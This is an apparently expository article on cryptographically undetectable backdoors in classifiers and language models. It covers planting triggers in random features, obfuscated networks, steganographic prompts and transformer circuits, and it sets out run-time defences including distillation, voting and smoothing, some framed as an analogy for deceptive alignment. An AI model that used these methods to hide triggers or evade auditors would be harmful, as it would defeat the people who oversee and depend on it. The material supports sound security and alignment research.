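Snoogle doesn't need to train the model. The backdoor flips the sign of the features regardless of the output weights, so Snoogle could supply only a file of "random" vectors and let the bank train the output layer. Retraining that layer on new data would not remove the backdoor either, as long as scores were not close to zero. Adding a constant to the score would weaken the effect, because the constant does not change sign with the features.

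This kind of backdoor lets Snoogle reverse any decision the classifier would have made from the bank's data, but it doesn't let Snoogle choose what the classifier learns. Snoogle can't use it to make the model more lenient towards one town or one party across ordinary inputs.

### A version with ReLUs

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each feature is ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and the network approves a loan if the average feature exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold is learned in training. Snoogle draws the gᵢ with variance 1 + θ in one secret direction ν and variance 1 in all others. The vector ν has length 1 and at most about √d non-zero entries. Finding it is a sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem.

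To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds λν to the application for some number λ. This spreads out the inputs to the ReLUs, which raises their average output because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the inputs have standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π). An ordinary application of length 1 with almost no component along ν gives σ = 1 and an average of 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, adding λν raises σ to 3 and the average to 1.20.

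However, the same edit would raise a clean network's average to 0.89, because any edit that makes the input longer widens the spread. With a threshold of 0.6, an applicant could be approved this way without any backdoor.

The argument that sparse PCA is hard assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. In that problem, each pair of people in a network of n is linked with probability 1/2, and then a secret group may be added by linking every pair within it. Telling whether the group was added appears infeasible when it has far fewer than √n members. This assumption is about typical random instances, so it is less well supported than the lattice assumption, which only needs the problem to be hard for some lattices.

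The ReLU backdoor is also easier to detect in a wider network. Unlike the pancakes, it changes the true covariance by a substantial amount, θ. Random error in the estimated covariance hides this change because the network has only about as many features as inputs, but an auditor with many more vectors drawn with the same θ would find it. The backdoor also works in only one direction, from refusal to approval.

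### Building it in Python

Collins and colleagues implemented the cosine version of the construction using only two standard libraries, numpy and scipy. Their main test used 64 inputs, 1,200 features, 6,000 training examples and a key that changed 10 inputs. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of decisions, well short of the near-certainty guaranteed by the theorem.

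The shortfall came from setting the precision r too low. The original proof sets r according to how far the classifier's scores stay from zero, which nobody knows before training. Collins and colleagues also found the proof's rule for choosing r poorly justified, though any large enough value works. Their program had picked r = 1, the smallest value that met the other constraints. With 10 as the relevant dimension, the bound on the accumulated error was √1200/10, or about 3.5, which is far too large to guarantee that the key flips a decision. Setting r = 3 cut the bound to 0.035, and the key then flipped at least 99.8% of decisions.

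Higher precision made the weights harder to generate. The obvious method draws Gaussian vectors and discards those whose inner product with the key is not close enough to a half-integer. At r = 1, it kept about 20% of them. At r = 3, with a key that used 32 or more inputs, it would have needed at least tens of millions of draws to fill 1,200 features. Collins and colleagues therefore derived an exact method from the formula for the pancakes. It picks a pancake at random, picks a position within its thickness, and fills in the remaining directions with ordinary Gaussian numbers, so it discards no vectors. With this method and r = 3, the key reversed at least 99.9% of decisions at all ten combinations of sizes tried.

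A random fake key reversed 48.9% of decisions in the main test. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but an outsider could also expect to reverse a decision after about two tries. Later researchers found that this backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

The backdoored models passed six detection tests, which compared the weights with a Gaussian, looked for unusual eigenvalues (the spectral test), and compared the outputs of backdoored and clean models. The tests also found no difference between two clean models, which shows that they rarely raise false alarms but not that they would catch a flawed backdoor. The spectral test could not have succeeded because it would have needed more than 10¹⁰⁰ features.

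None of the six was a lattice attack or a direct search for the key, though either would have been a more serious test at these sizes. Collins and colleagues expected detection to get easier as the key touched a larger share of the inputs, but they found no such trend. The 2022 proof suggests that detection should get harder, because its security comes from the number of inputs the key touches. Collins and colleagues did not implement the reduction to lattice problems or try a detector that chooses its queries based on earlier answers.

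### One fixed key and one untrained layer

A single before-and-after pair of applications exposes the key, which would give the bank proof of tampering. The bank could compute ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every feature and count how many fall within 0.001 of a half-integer. About 0.2% would in a clean network, and nearly all would in one backdoored to that precision. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

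The edited application also has to make sense. Adding a vector works when the inputs are continuous, but a bank would notice a 0.3 in a yes-or-no field.

The largest restriction is that training must leave the random features unchanged. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts every layer, and even small adjustments can undo the half turns. With a key of length 6.3, as in the main Python test, moving one weight vector by 0.08 along the key shifts its wave by another half turn, so that feature no longer flips. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

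## How far do the constructions reach into deep networks and language models?

Most networks in use have no block of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, where Snoogle could hide a pattern. Even so, several groups have extended the 2022 constructions to deep classifiers and language models since 2024, often by changing what the client expects an honest model to look like.

### When honest models are scrambled too

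The signature backdoor works in any network, but an inspector who reads the weights can find the signature verifier. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* removes this weakness by assuming that honest companies also deliver networks with unreadable weights. The company trains a model by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a neural network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might do this because readable weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data.

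They assume indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, iO ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This alone doesn't hide a signature verifier, because a circuit with a verifier behaves differently from one without it on inputs that contain a valid signature. Nobody can find such an input without the signing key, but these inputs exist, so the two circuits don't meet the condition.

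A pseudorandom generator closes the gap. This is a function G that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. Snoogle picks a secret n-bit string s and writes c = G(s) into the circuit. The circuit checks for a signature only if the input also contains a string that G maps to c. The standard argument compares this backdoored circuit with a jammed version, in which c is truly random:

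1. G has at most 2ⁿ outputs among the 2²ⁿ strings of that length, so a random c is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.
2. In nearly every jammed circuit, therefore, no input can pass the check, and the circuit gives the same answers as the honest one. If the company pads the honest circuit to the same size, iO makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The jammed and backdoored circuits differ only in c. Anyone who could tell them apart could also tell the output of G from random bits.

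Therefore, no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even if they can see every weight. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so a customer who studies a cleaned application may learn s but still can't sign a different application.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist for any training procedure that ends with the obfuscation step, assuming that iO and one-way functions exist. Snoogle has to write the final weights but doesn't have to change the data or the training. Cryptographers have built candidate iO schemes based on well-studied problems, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether something weaker than iO would be enough.

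Obfuscation can also hide much broader changes than a rare trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a 2021 construction that uses iO and signatures to produce a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong. No efficient test can distinguish it from a model that generalises well. This guarantee can only apply to auditors who have no fresh labelled examples, because a handful would expose the model.

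### Triggers made of words

Snoogle can hide a signature in the low-order bits of an image, but a sentence has no such bits. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The key holder rewrites a prompt so that its wording carries the secret bits, and the model decodes them and runs the backdoor's check.

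The theorem takes this function as given, but in practice the number of bits it can hide would matter a great deal. If a rewrite could hide one bit in every five words, a 512-bit signature alone would need a prompt of about 2,560 words. The extension also builds on the obfuscated networks, so it does not cover language models released in the usual form.

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), by Draguns and colleagues, uses no obfuscation and offers a weaker guarantee. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, the method compiles cryptographic functions into transformer modules and inserts them directly into a model's weights. The resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient party can find an input that activates it, even by studying the weights.

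Suppose, for example, that a model applies a one-way function to part of each prompt and shows a hidden behaviour only when the result matches a stored value. Anyone with the weights can read the stored value, but they would have to invert the function to work out the trigger from it. Red-teamers could therefore search for a long time without ever seeing the behaviour.

Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might well recognise the compiled circuit, as with the signature backdoor. The attacker also needs to write the weights directly.

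### A vector that the first layer cancels

Bogdanov and colleagues return to hiding the backdoor in random numbers, but they allow any number of trained layers after the random one. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m, and it must stay fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255. The later layers together must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points by at most fixed factors.

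The last condition rules out many ordinary networks. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it can reduce the distance between two different inputs to zero. A final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores does the same. The proof needs the condition because an outsider might otherwise find two inputs that the later layers map to the same output, without having to attack the first layer.

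The backdoor key is a vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1 and which A maps almost to zero. For example, a first layer with four inputs and one output might have weights (0.91, −0.40, 0.70, 1.20) and key z = (1, 1, 1, −1). Four pixels with brightnesses (120, 40, 200, 90) give an output of 341.20. Adding z changes each pixel by one level, to (121, 41, 201, 89), and the output to 341.21. Raising all four pixels by one level instead would increase the output by 2.41. An outsider can try all 16 sign patterns for four inputs, but 784 inputs have about 10²³⁶. In a real layer, z also has to nearly cancel in all m rows of A at once.

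Snoogle was selling the power to reverse a decision, which the random-feature backdoor provides, whereas z changes the application and keeps the decision the same. This would be more useful against a system that treats two images as a match when their outputs are close. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such pairs could produce false negatives or planted false positives in sensitive systems. They also propose an honest use, in which z proves who trained the model. Anyone can check the proof by feeding the model the zero vector and z and comparing the outputs.

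### Planting the vector

To plant z, the attacker picks its signs at random and draws each row of A so that the row's product with z is tiny. In effect, the attacker draws an honest Gaussian row and replaces its component along z with a very small one. Everything after that, including the training data and the weight updates, follows the honest procedure.

This would be easy to spot if honest matrices had no such vectors, but they have many. The product of an honest row with a fixed z has a standard deviation of √n. It falls within κ√n of zero with probability about 0.8κ when κ is small, so all m rows do so with probability about (0.8κ)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ candidates for z, so the expected number that work is

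2ⁿ · (0.8κ)ᵐ.

This stays large as long as κ is somewhat above 2^(−n/m). The attacker can therefore make the products that small, and a typical honest matrix would still have vectors that give equally small products.

The doctored matrices do not exactly follow the Gaussian distribution, because a matrix with more of these vectors has more chances of being drawn. If N(A) is the number of working vectors for a matrix A, planting multiplies the probability of A by N(A) divided by its average. The two distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same N(A). Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) varies little when m is much smaller than n, and from this they derive the total variation distance of about √(m/n). They prove this closeness without any cryptographic assumption, and rely on the hardness of lattice problems only to show that outsiders cannot find a vector like z.

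### How strong is the backdoor?

Bogdanov and colleagues also measure what the key is worth. They define backdoor strength as a ratio:

strength = (closest pair of outputs an efficient outsider can find) / (largest gap between M(x) and M(x + z)).

Here M is the model, and the outsider may choose any two different inputs. A strength of 1 means that the key holder can guarantee nothing an outsider couldn't match. The theorem puts the strength at no less than about

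2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The bound leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so numbers taken from it are only a rough guide.

| First layer (m × n) | Distance, √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | After dividing by √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 784 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 × 150,528 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| 100 × 1,000,000 | 0.01 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | about 10³⁰⁰⁶ |

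The second row corresponds to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels compressed to 1,000 numbers. There the backdoor is well hidden and extremely strong, and only a huge distortion β would change that. But β can grow quickly with depth. The bound assumes leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With the common constant of 0.01, each layer can multiply β by 100. The guarantee holds in fairly deep networks only because 2^(n/m) grows so fast when the first layer compresses heavily.

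The theorem guarantees very little for the 256 × 784 layer, which is the one Bogdanov and colleagues built. A distance of 0.57 would allow a good distinguisher, and a strength of 0.02 is negligible. Even the quick test of adding up the squared weights works to some extent at this size. The sum averages 200,704 in an honest layer and about 256 less in a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about 634. A threshold halfway between the two averages gives an advantage of about 0.16, or 58% correct guesses.

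### The Fashion-MNIST test

The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. They did not train a classifier because reducing the output to ten scores would have broken the bi-Lipschitz condition. They also added a training penalty to keep the later layers from distorting distances.

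A simple linear classifier working from the embeddings got about 89% of test pictures right, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Useful learning was therefore possible under the conditions, at least on an easy task. The researchers then greyed the pictures slightly, to keep every pixel in range, and added a scaled-up z to make the backdoor's effect visible. Greying cut the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

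Giving up statistical closeness could shrink the gap by orders of magnitude, depending on how much was given up. The paper does not calculate the total variation distance for any of these settings. The test shows that the mechanism survives training of the later layers, but it doesn't show a backdoor that is both hidden and strong at this size.

A separate test on single layers compared the planted vector with the best vectors that four algorithms could find. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the layer mapped the planted vector to a point about 10⁻¹⁰ from zero. The best vectors from three of the algorithms landed 0.03 to 0.13 from zero, 200 to 400 million times as far. Bogdanov and colleagues tried the fourth, the lattice algorithm LLL, on layers with up to 50 inputs. It found the planted vector only when the layer mapped that vector extremely close to zero.

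These strengths far exceed what the theorem guarantees because the products are far smaller than 2^(−n/m). An honestly generated matrix of that size would almost never have such a vector, so an auditor with unlimited time could find one and prove tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail, but they leave the question open.

### A hidden key can be worthless

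Bogdanov and colleagues report that, by this measure, the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has a strength below one, so an efficient outsider can produce better adversarial examples than the key holder can with the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation and do not spell out the attack.

The criticism doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but Snoogle's customers would be paying for something they could do themselves, and the bank would have been just as exposed if it had bought a clean network of the same kind. The 2022 definition doesn't require the key to add anything to the weaknesses the model already had.

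### Editing classifiers that are already trained

The first attempts to carry white-box undetectability over to standard image classifiers appeared in May 2026. These networks have an encoder, which turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into class scores. Choudhary and colleagues leave the encoder alone and edit the head. They first search for a fixed pattern of pixel changes, of at most 24 brightness levels out of 255, that strongly shifts k randomly chosen entries of the encoder's output. The average shift in those entries gives them a secret direction s. They then replace some of the head's weight columns w with

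w + η + ξs,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in every entry, and ξ is a random number with standard deviation σ. The target class gets the largest ξ, so adding the pattern to an image raises the score of that class more than the others.

The reference models contain the noise η but not the term ξs. Telling them apart from the backdoored models is a sparse PCA problem, the same kind of problem that makes the ReLU backdoor of 2022 hard to detect. The theorem covers any number of altered layers, as long as that number stays fixed as the layers get wider.

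Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). Each entry below gives the share of triggered images that the model put in the target class, followed by the loss of ordinary accuracy in percentage points.

| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5%, −6.1 | 93.5%, −8.5 | 99.6%, −0.2 |
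| SVHN | 75.5%, −5.9 | 80.4%, −9.1 | 95.5%, −1.4 |
| GTSRB | 75.0%, −7.9 | 60.8%, −7.0 | 70.8%, −0.4 |

The accuracy losses are a problem for the claim of undetectability. On CIFAR-10, the noisy reference versions of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored versions averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. An auditor who flagged every model below 85% would catch most of the backdoored models and almost none of the reference models. The theorem assumes an auditor who knows the data distribution, so it allows this test. The test would work much less well on the Vision Transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

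The test settings also fall outside the range in which sparse PCA is thought to be hard. The theorem requires σ²/τ² to be well below

k · √(log d / t),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer and t the number of altered columns. In the experiments the square root was roughly 1, while σ²/τ² was between 128 and 1,164 times k. It therefore exceeded the limit by a factor of about 100 or more. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the ratio did not rise systematically with the width of the layer, which is compatible with a theorem about ever wider layers. But the limit grows so slowly with width that, ignoring constants, a layer would need more than 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs to reach it.

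With these settings, the noise in ResNet-18 moves each altered column by about 23τ, while the secret term typically moves it by 96τ or more. An auditor who has the original weights, as would happen if someone tampered with a well-known public model, could subtract them and see that most of the altered columns had moved along nearly the same line. The theorem is supposed to hold even against such an auditor.

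The three published detectors in the experiments, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, make neither comparison. They all try to reconstruct a trigger, and their mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, respectively. FeatureRE usually flagged every model or none. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, though with only ten pairs of models in each. The low overall average shows that existing tools have trouble reconstructing this trigger, which is a much narrower finding than undetectability.

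Choudhary and colleagues also trained the heads further on a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. After 20 passes through these images, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 in the small network and the Vision Transformer. In ResNet-18, its success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 3.1% on SVHN. Ordinary accuracy recovered quickly whether or not the backdoor survived, so a client could not treat that recovery as a sign that the model was safe.

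### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce this distribution of noisy models. The noisy models also don't match the originals perfectly. Choudhary and colleagues found that the two agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images, depending on the network and dataset.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by amplifying a direction the network has learned. They add a linear layer just before the output, train the network normally, and collect the layer's activations for images from a source class and a target class. A logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two. They keep only the direction's largest entries and use this sparse vector as the key. They then increase the variance of the layer's weights along that direction and merge the layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the standard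 architecture. Finally, they search for a change to the input that pushes images of the source class across the boundary.

They tested this on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, using natural photographs and biomedical images, and reported consistently high attack success with a negligible loss of accuracy. They tried to disable the backdoor by pruning and retraining the network, clipping its weights and adding noise to them. They also applied two methods for reconstructing triggers, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. None of these neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

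Eggen and colleagues show that detecting the backdoor amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, but they only conjecture that this is intractable in practice. Not knowing the distributions doesn't necessarily make the test hard, because a client could train several clean models by the same recipe and compare their output layers with the suspect model's. They limit their claim to clients who have no clean models to compare.

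The key is also less secret than in the earlier constructions. It comes from the network's own activations, whereas Snoogle's random-feature key was an arbitrary vector hidden behind a lattice problem. An outsider with the weights and some images of both classes could therefore fit a similar regression. Neither of the May 2026 papers proves a lower bound on backdoor strength, and image classifiers have many adversarial examples even without tampering.

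### The constructions compared

Every construction so far needs an attacker who writes the weights or chooses the random numbers used to produce them. The constructions for deep networks also require the honest model to contain obfuscated circuits, keep a random first layer, or carry added noise. No proof covers white-box undetectability for a language model that a company trained and released in the ordinary way.

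| Construction | What the attacker controls | Assumption | Models | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The weights | One-way functions | Any classifier with room in its inputs | Black-box undetectable, non-replicable |
| Cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random features | Lattice problems, through CLWE | One hidden layer with frozen random features | White-box undetectable, replicable, strength below one |
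| Random ReLUs (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random features | Sparse PCA | One hidden layer with a learned threshold | White-box undetectable, with an advantage that tends to zero |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The weights | iO and one-way functions, plus a steganographic function for language models | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | White-box undetectable, non-replicable |
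| Cryptographic transformer circuits (Draguns and colleagues) | The weights | Standard cryptography | Transformer language models | Nobody can efficiently find the trigger, but the circuit may be visible |
| Planted vector (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The random first layer | None for hiding, lattice problems for strength | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers | Statistically undetectable up to about √(m/n), strength of order 2^(n/m) before other factors |
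| Sparse edits (Choudhary and colleagues) | The weights of the head | Sparse PCA | Trained image classifiers with fully connected heads | White-box undetectable against noisy reference models, but not at the settings tested |
| Amplified directions (Eggen and colleagues) | The training run and the output layer | An unproved conjecture about trained weights | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | No proof, but the backdoor resisted five defences |

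## What can a defender do about a backdoor that cannot be found?

A bank that can never establish whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor can still check each application before acting on the classifier's decision. This may be easier than judging the whole model, because a backdoor does harm only when an input contains the trigger, and the bank has that input available to examine.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied this kind of check at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, they call a class of models defendable if a defender, given one input at run time, can tell whether it is the trigger. Backdoors interest them as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it notices signs of training and stops when those signs are missing.

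### A game with a random trigger

The game starts with a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
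4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender says which pair it received.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on any number of random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing would win half the time.

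In the bank's terms, one applicant picked at random pays Snoogle, and Snoogle then rigs the classifier to reverse the decision on that application.

The attacker must choose f before seeing x*, and this order matters. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random bit strings, and that each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see x* first, it could choose the f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would have a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases would look identical, so no defender could do better than guessing.

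In the actual game, the attacker commits to f before seeing the trigger x*. The trigger is almost certainly an input where f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can then win by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1. An attacker who could choose the trigger would have the same advantage as one who saw it before committing to f.

This rule also limits what the results cover. Snoogle's original service edits applications, so Snoogle has some control over where the triggered inputs lie. A defence that works against a random trigger may fail against edited applications.

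### VC dimension

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. One measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose each classifier in a class approves applicants whose income is above its own threshold. For any single applicant, the class contains one classifier that approves them and another that refuses them. But given two applicants with different incomes, no classifier approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. If each classifier instead approves incomes between a lower and an upper limit, the class can label two applicants with different incomes in all four ways. No classifier can approve the poorest and richest of three applicants while refusing the one in the middle,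 so this class has a VC dimension of 2.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of at most

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ leaves out constant factors, and that some method achieves it. The confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

To see why no defender can do better, take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives each input probability 1/d, chooses f's labels at random, and creates the backdoored function by flipping only the label of x*. The two functions then disagree on a share 1/d of inputs, and the defender sees random labels in either case. If ε is smaller than 1/d, the attacker can instead give all but one of the inputs probability ε each and assign the remaining probability to the last one. The defender then has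 to guess only when the input is one of the rare ones, which happens with probability about dε.

### Retraining and voting

The defender tries to work out what the original function would have output for the input, and rejects the input if the function they have gives a different output.

The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and trains a new function on these examples alone, a method called distillation. If none of the examples falls where f and f* disagree, every label matches f's output, and the new function can predict f's output on x*. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

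Using more examples makes each new function more accurate, but also makes it more likely that at least one example has a backdoored label. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples per round, which keeps that probability at or below 20%.

Suppose that d = 10 and ε is one in a million. Each round then uses 200,000 examples. A learning method from 1994, by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, has an error rate of at most d divided by the number of examples plus one, which here is about 0.005%. With 2,000 rounds, the bounds in the proof work out as follows:

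- The vote wrongly rejects an ordinary input with probability at most 0.01%.
- The vote misses the trigger with probability at most about 0.025%. Most of this comes from learning errors, and the rest from the chance that unusually many rounds drew a backdoored label.

The defender therefore wins at least 99.98% of the time. If ε were one in a thousand, each round could use only 200 examples, and the guaranteed win rate would fall to about 85%. If ε were one in a hundred, the bounds would not guarantee any win rate.

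A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so ε has to be extremely small for the defense to work on large networks. But an attacker who wants to pass accuracy tests must keep ε extremely small anyway. This rarity helps hide the backdoor from an auditor of the model, but it also makes the trigger detectable at run time, at least to a defender with unlimited computing time. The backdoored function has to make an exception for one input, and a function learned from ordinary examples is unlikely to make the same exception.

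In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give another way to find a more ordinary function. They sample functions close to the suspect one, with a probability that falls exponentially as a function's disagreement with it grows, and compare their answers on the input. The neighbourhood must be small enough for the sampled functions to be accurate, but large enough that centring it on f* instead of f makes little difference. The guarantee is weaker than the previous method's by only a logarithmic factor. The defender can also check whether the method is working in a particular case by measuring how often the sampled functions agree with the suspect one on ordinary inputs.

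The bank could go further and replace Snoogle's classifier with a distilled model, trained on the classifier's answers to ordinary applications. Those applications would almost never contain a trigger, so the new model probably wouldn't learn the backdoor, but it would copy any disposition that showed in the answers. The bank would also have to do its own training, which it had hired Snoogle to avoid.

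### When the defender has limited time

The 1994 learning method takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial.

Every class of functions that is efficiently learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can run the learning algorithm in each round of the vote. PAC learning requires the algorithm to find a function with a small error rate from a polynomial number of random labelled examples. It must succeed with high probability for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

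The converse fails, but the only known counterexamples are rather artificial classes. One is a collection of 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but the attacker has no valid f* to choose because any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. In a variation, each function's output may be changed on one input, which is listed in the function's description. The attacker then always has a valid move, but the defender only needs to check whether the input is the listed one.

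### Why circuits are not efficiently defendable

Snoogle can win the game if the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its secret key K. Cryptographers can "puncture" such a key at a chosen input x*, producing a key that computes the function everywhere else but gives no usable information about its value at x*.

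The attacker lets f be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function. After seeing the trigger, it builds f* as an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and has the wrong answer written in for x*. The argument that no efficient defender can tell the two cases apart goes through an intermediate circuit:

1. The trigger is random, so f with a fresh input has the same distribution as f with x*.
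2. The intermediate circuit uses the punctured key but has the correct answer written in for x*. It behaves exactly like f, so iO hides the difference.
3. The intermediate circuit and f* differ only in the bit written in for x*. Anyone who could tell them apart could also tell the true value at x* from a random bit, using only the punctured key.

The two functions disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ, and the circuits' VC dimension is at most polynomial in n. A defender with unlimited time would therefore win almost every game, but an efficient defender can hardly do better than guessing.

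Anyone who had the original key K could detect the trigger with a single calculation, by comparing the function's true value with the circuit's answer. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, suggests that defenders who can see how a model was built might avoid the negative result, for example by examining the training data and monitoring the model during training. This hope is reasonable, but the theorem supports it only for this construction, where knowing K is enough to expose the trigger. As Kaneko points out, the attacker in this game also chooses the function directly, which someone who only poisons data cannot do.

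### Decision trees and the depth of a leaf

For decision trees, the defender doesn't need to retrain anything. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf at depth k. The defender checks the depth of the leaf that the input reaches and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

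Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree f and a leaf at depth b in f*. The two trees give opposite answers on every input that satisfies the conditions of both leaves, which is at least 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. That share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger's depth in f is therefore almost always less than 20, so its depth in f* must be more than 20. A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 20 or more will be wrong about 0.1% of the time at most.

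Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function computes its answer instead of on what a similar function would output. They hope that comparable methods exist for richer classes, but an example found by Thomas Read shows that a simple version fails for Boolean formulas. His backdoored formula differs from the original on only one input. On a random input, each of its gates receives any given combination of signals with probability at least 1/8. The trigger therefore never produces an unusual signal at any single gate, and a monitor that looked for one would miss it. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula in a simpler form first. It is not known whether shallow circuits, of logarithmic depth, are efficiently defendable.

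### Averaging over noisy inputs

The bank might prefer to disable any backdoor without first looking for a trigger. Further training won't reliably do this, since Snoogle can write weights that gradient descent never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues instead propose randomized smoothing, which leaves the model unchanged. For each application, the bank adds different random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's scores.

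Suppose the model h gives each application a score between −1 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every entry. The smoothed score h̃ then satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for any model, however maliciously Snoogle built it. If σ is 20 times the length of Snoogle's edit, the edit can change the score by at most 0.19. About 1,060 noisy queries are enough to estimate the smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99% probability, regardless of how many entries an application has.

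Smoothing also blurs differences that the bank wants the score to reflect. If the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and applications are spread evenly over some region, smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is now the number of inputs. This bound is weak at realistic sizes. For a model with 10,000 inputs between −1 and 1 and an average error of 0.05, the paper's choice of parameters gives L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the average error is at most 0.15 and that the score changes by less than 0.25 for edits shorter than about 0.03. With L that small, correct scores can differ by at most 0.2 across applications, so a constant guess would have a smaller guaranteed error than the smoothed model.

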